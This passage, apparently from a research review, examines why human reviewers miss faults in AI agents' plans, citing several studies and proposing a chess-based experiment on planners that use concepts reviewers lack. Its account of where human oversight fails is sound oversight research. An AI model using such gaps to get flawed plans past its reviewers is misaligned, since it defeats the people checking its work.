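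The programming study best separates the reasons people miss faults, because it records what each person checked and whether that check could have revealed the fault. Only six of its 43 failures came from people who did nothing beyond the compulsory check, so inattention alone explains few of them. The study provides less evidence about why so many people settled for a general check. They may have trusted the agent, thought the task unimportant or not known what else to test. Skilled programmers did better, which suggests that not knowing what to test was part of the reason.

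In the third trace study, the same people used both versions, so it can test whether the display was the problem. They caught as many errors with each, which suggests that better organisation alone wasn't enough, and their higher confidence suggests some misplaced trust. *Plan-Then-Execute* measured trust and mental load but not what people noticed, so a participant who trusted the flawed currency plan may have missed the combined step, or may have seen it and thought it would work. In the Auckland Aces example, missing detail is clearly the cause, because the fault wasn't in the text of either plan.

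None of these studies tests a planner that uses concepts the reviewer lacks. The participants knew what refunds and ticket prices were, and they would have understood each fault if somebody had pointed it out. The studies show how often people miss faults in favourable conditions, when they need only more evidence, more time or a better question to catch them. Faults that involve unfamiliar concepts would presumably be harder to catch, but nobody has measured how much harder.

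The closest evidence is the experiment in which four grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, but they had to find moves, not approve someone else's plan. Researchers could adapt it by showing players two long continuations, one of which fails for a reason that only the new concept reveals, and asking which they would accept. Half the players would learn the concept first, and the others would spend the same time on ordinary puzzles. Every player would see all the moves and have plenty of time, so if those who learned the concept judged better, the concept would be the likely reason.
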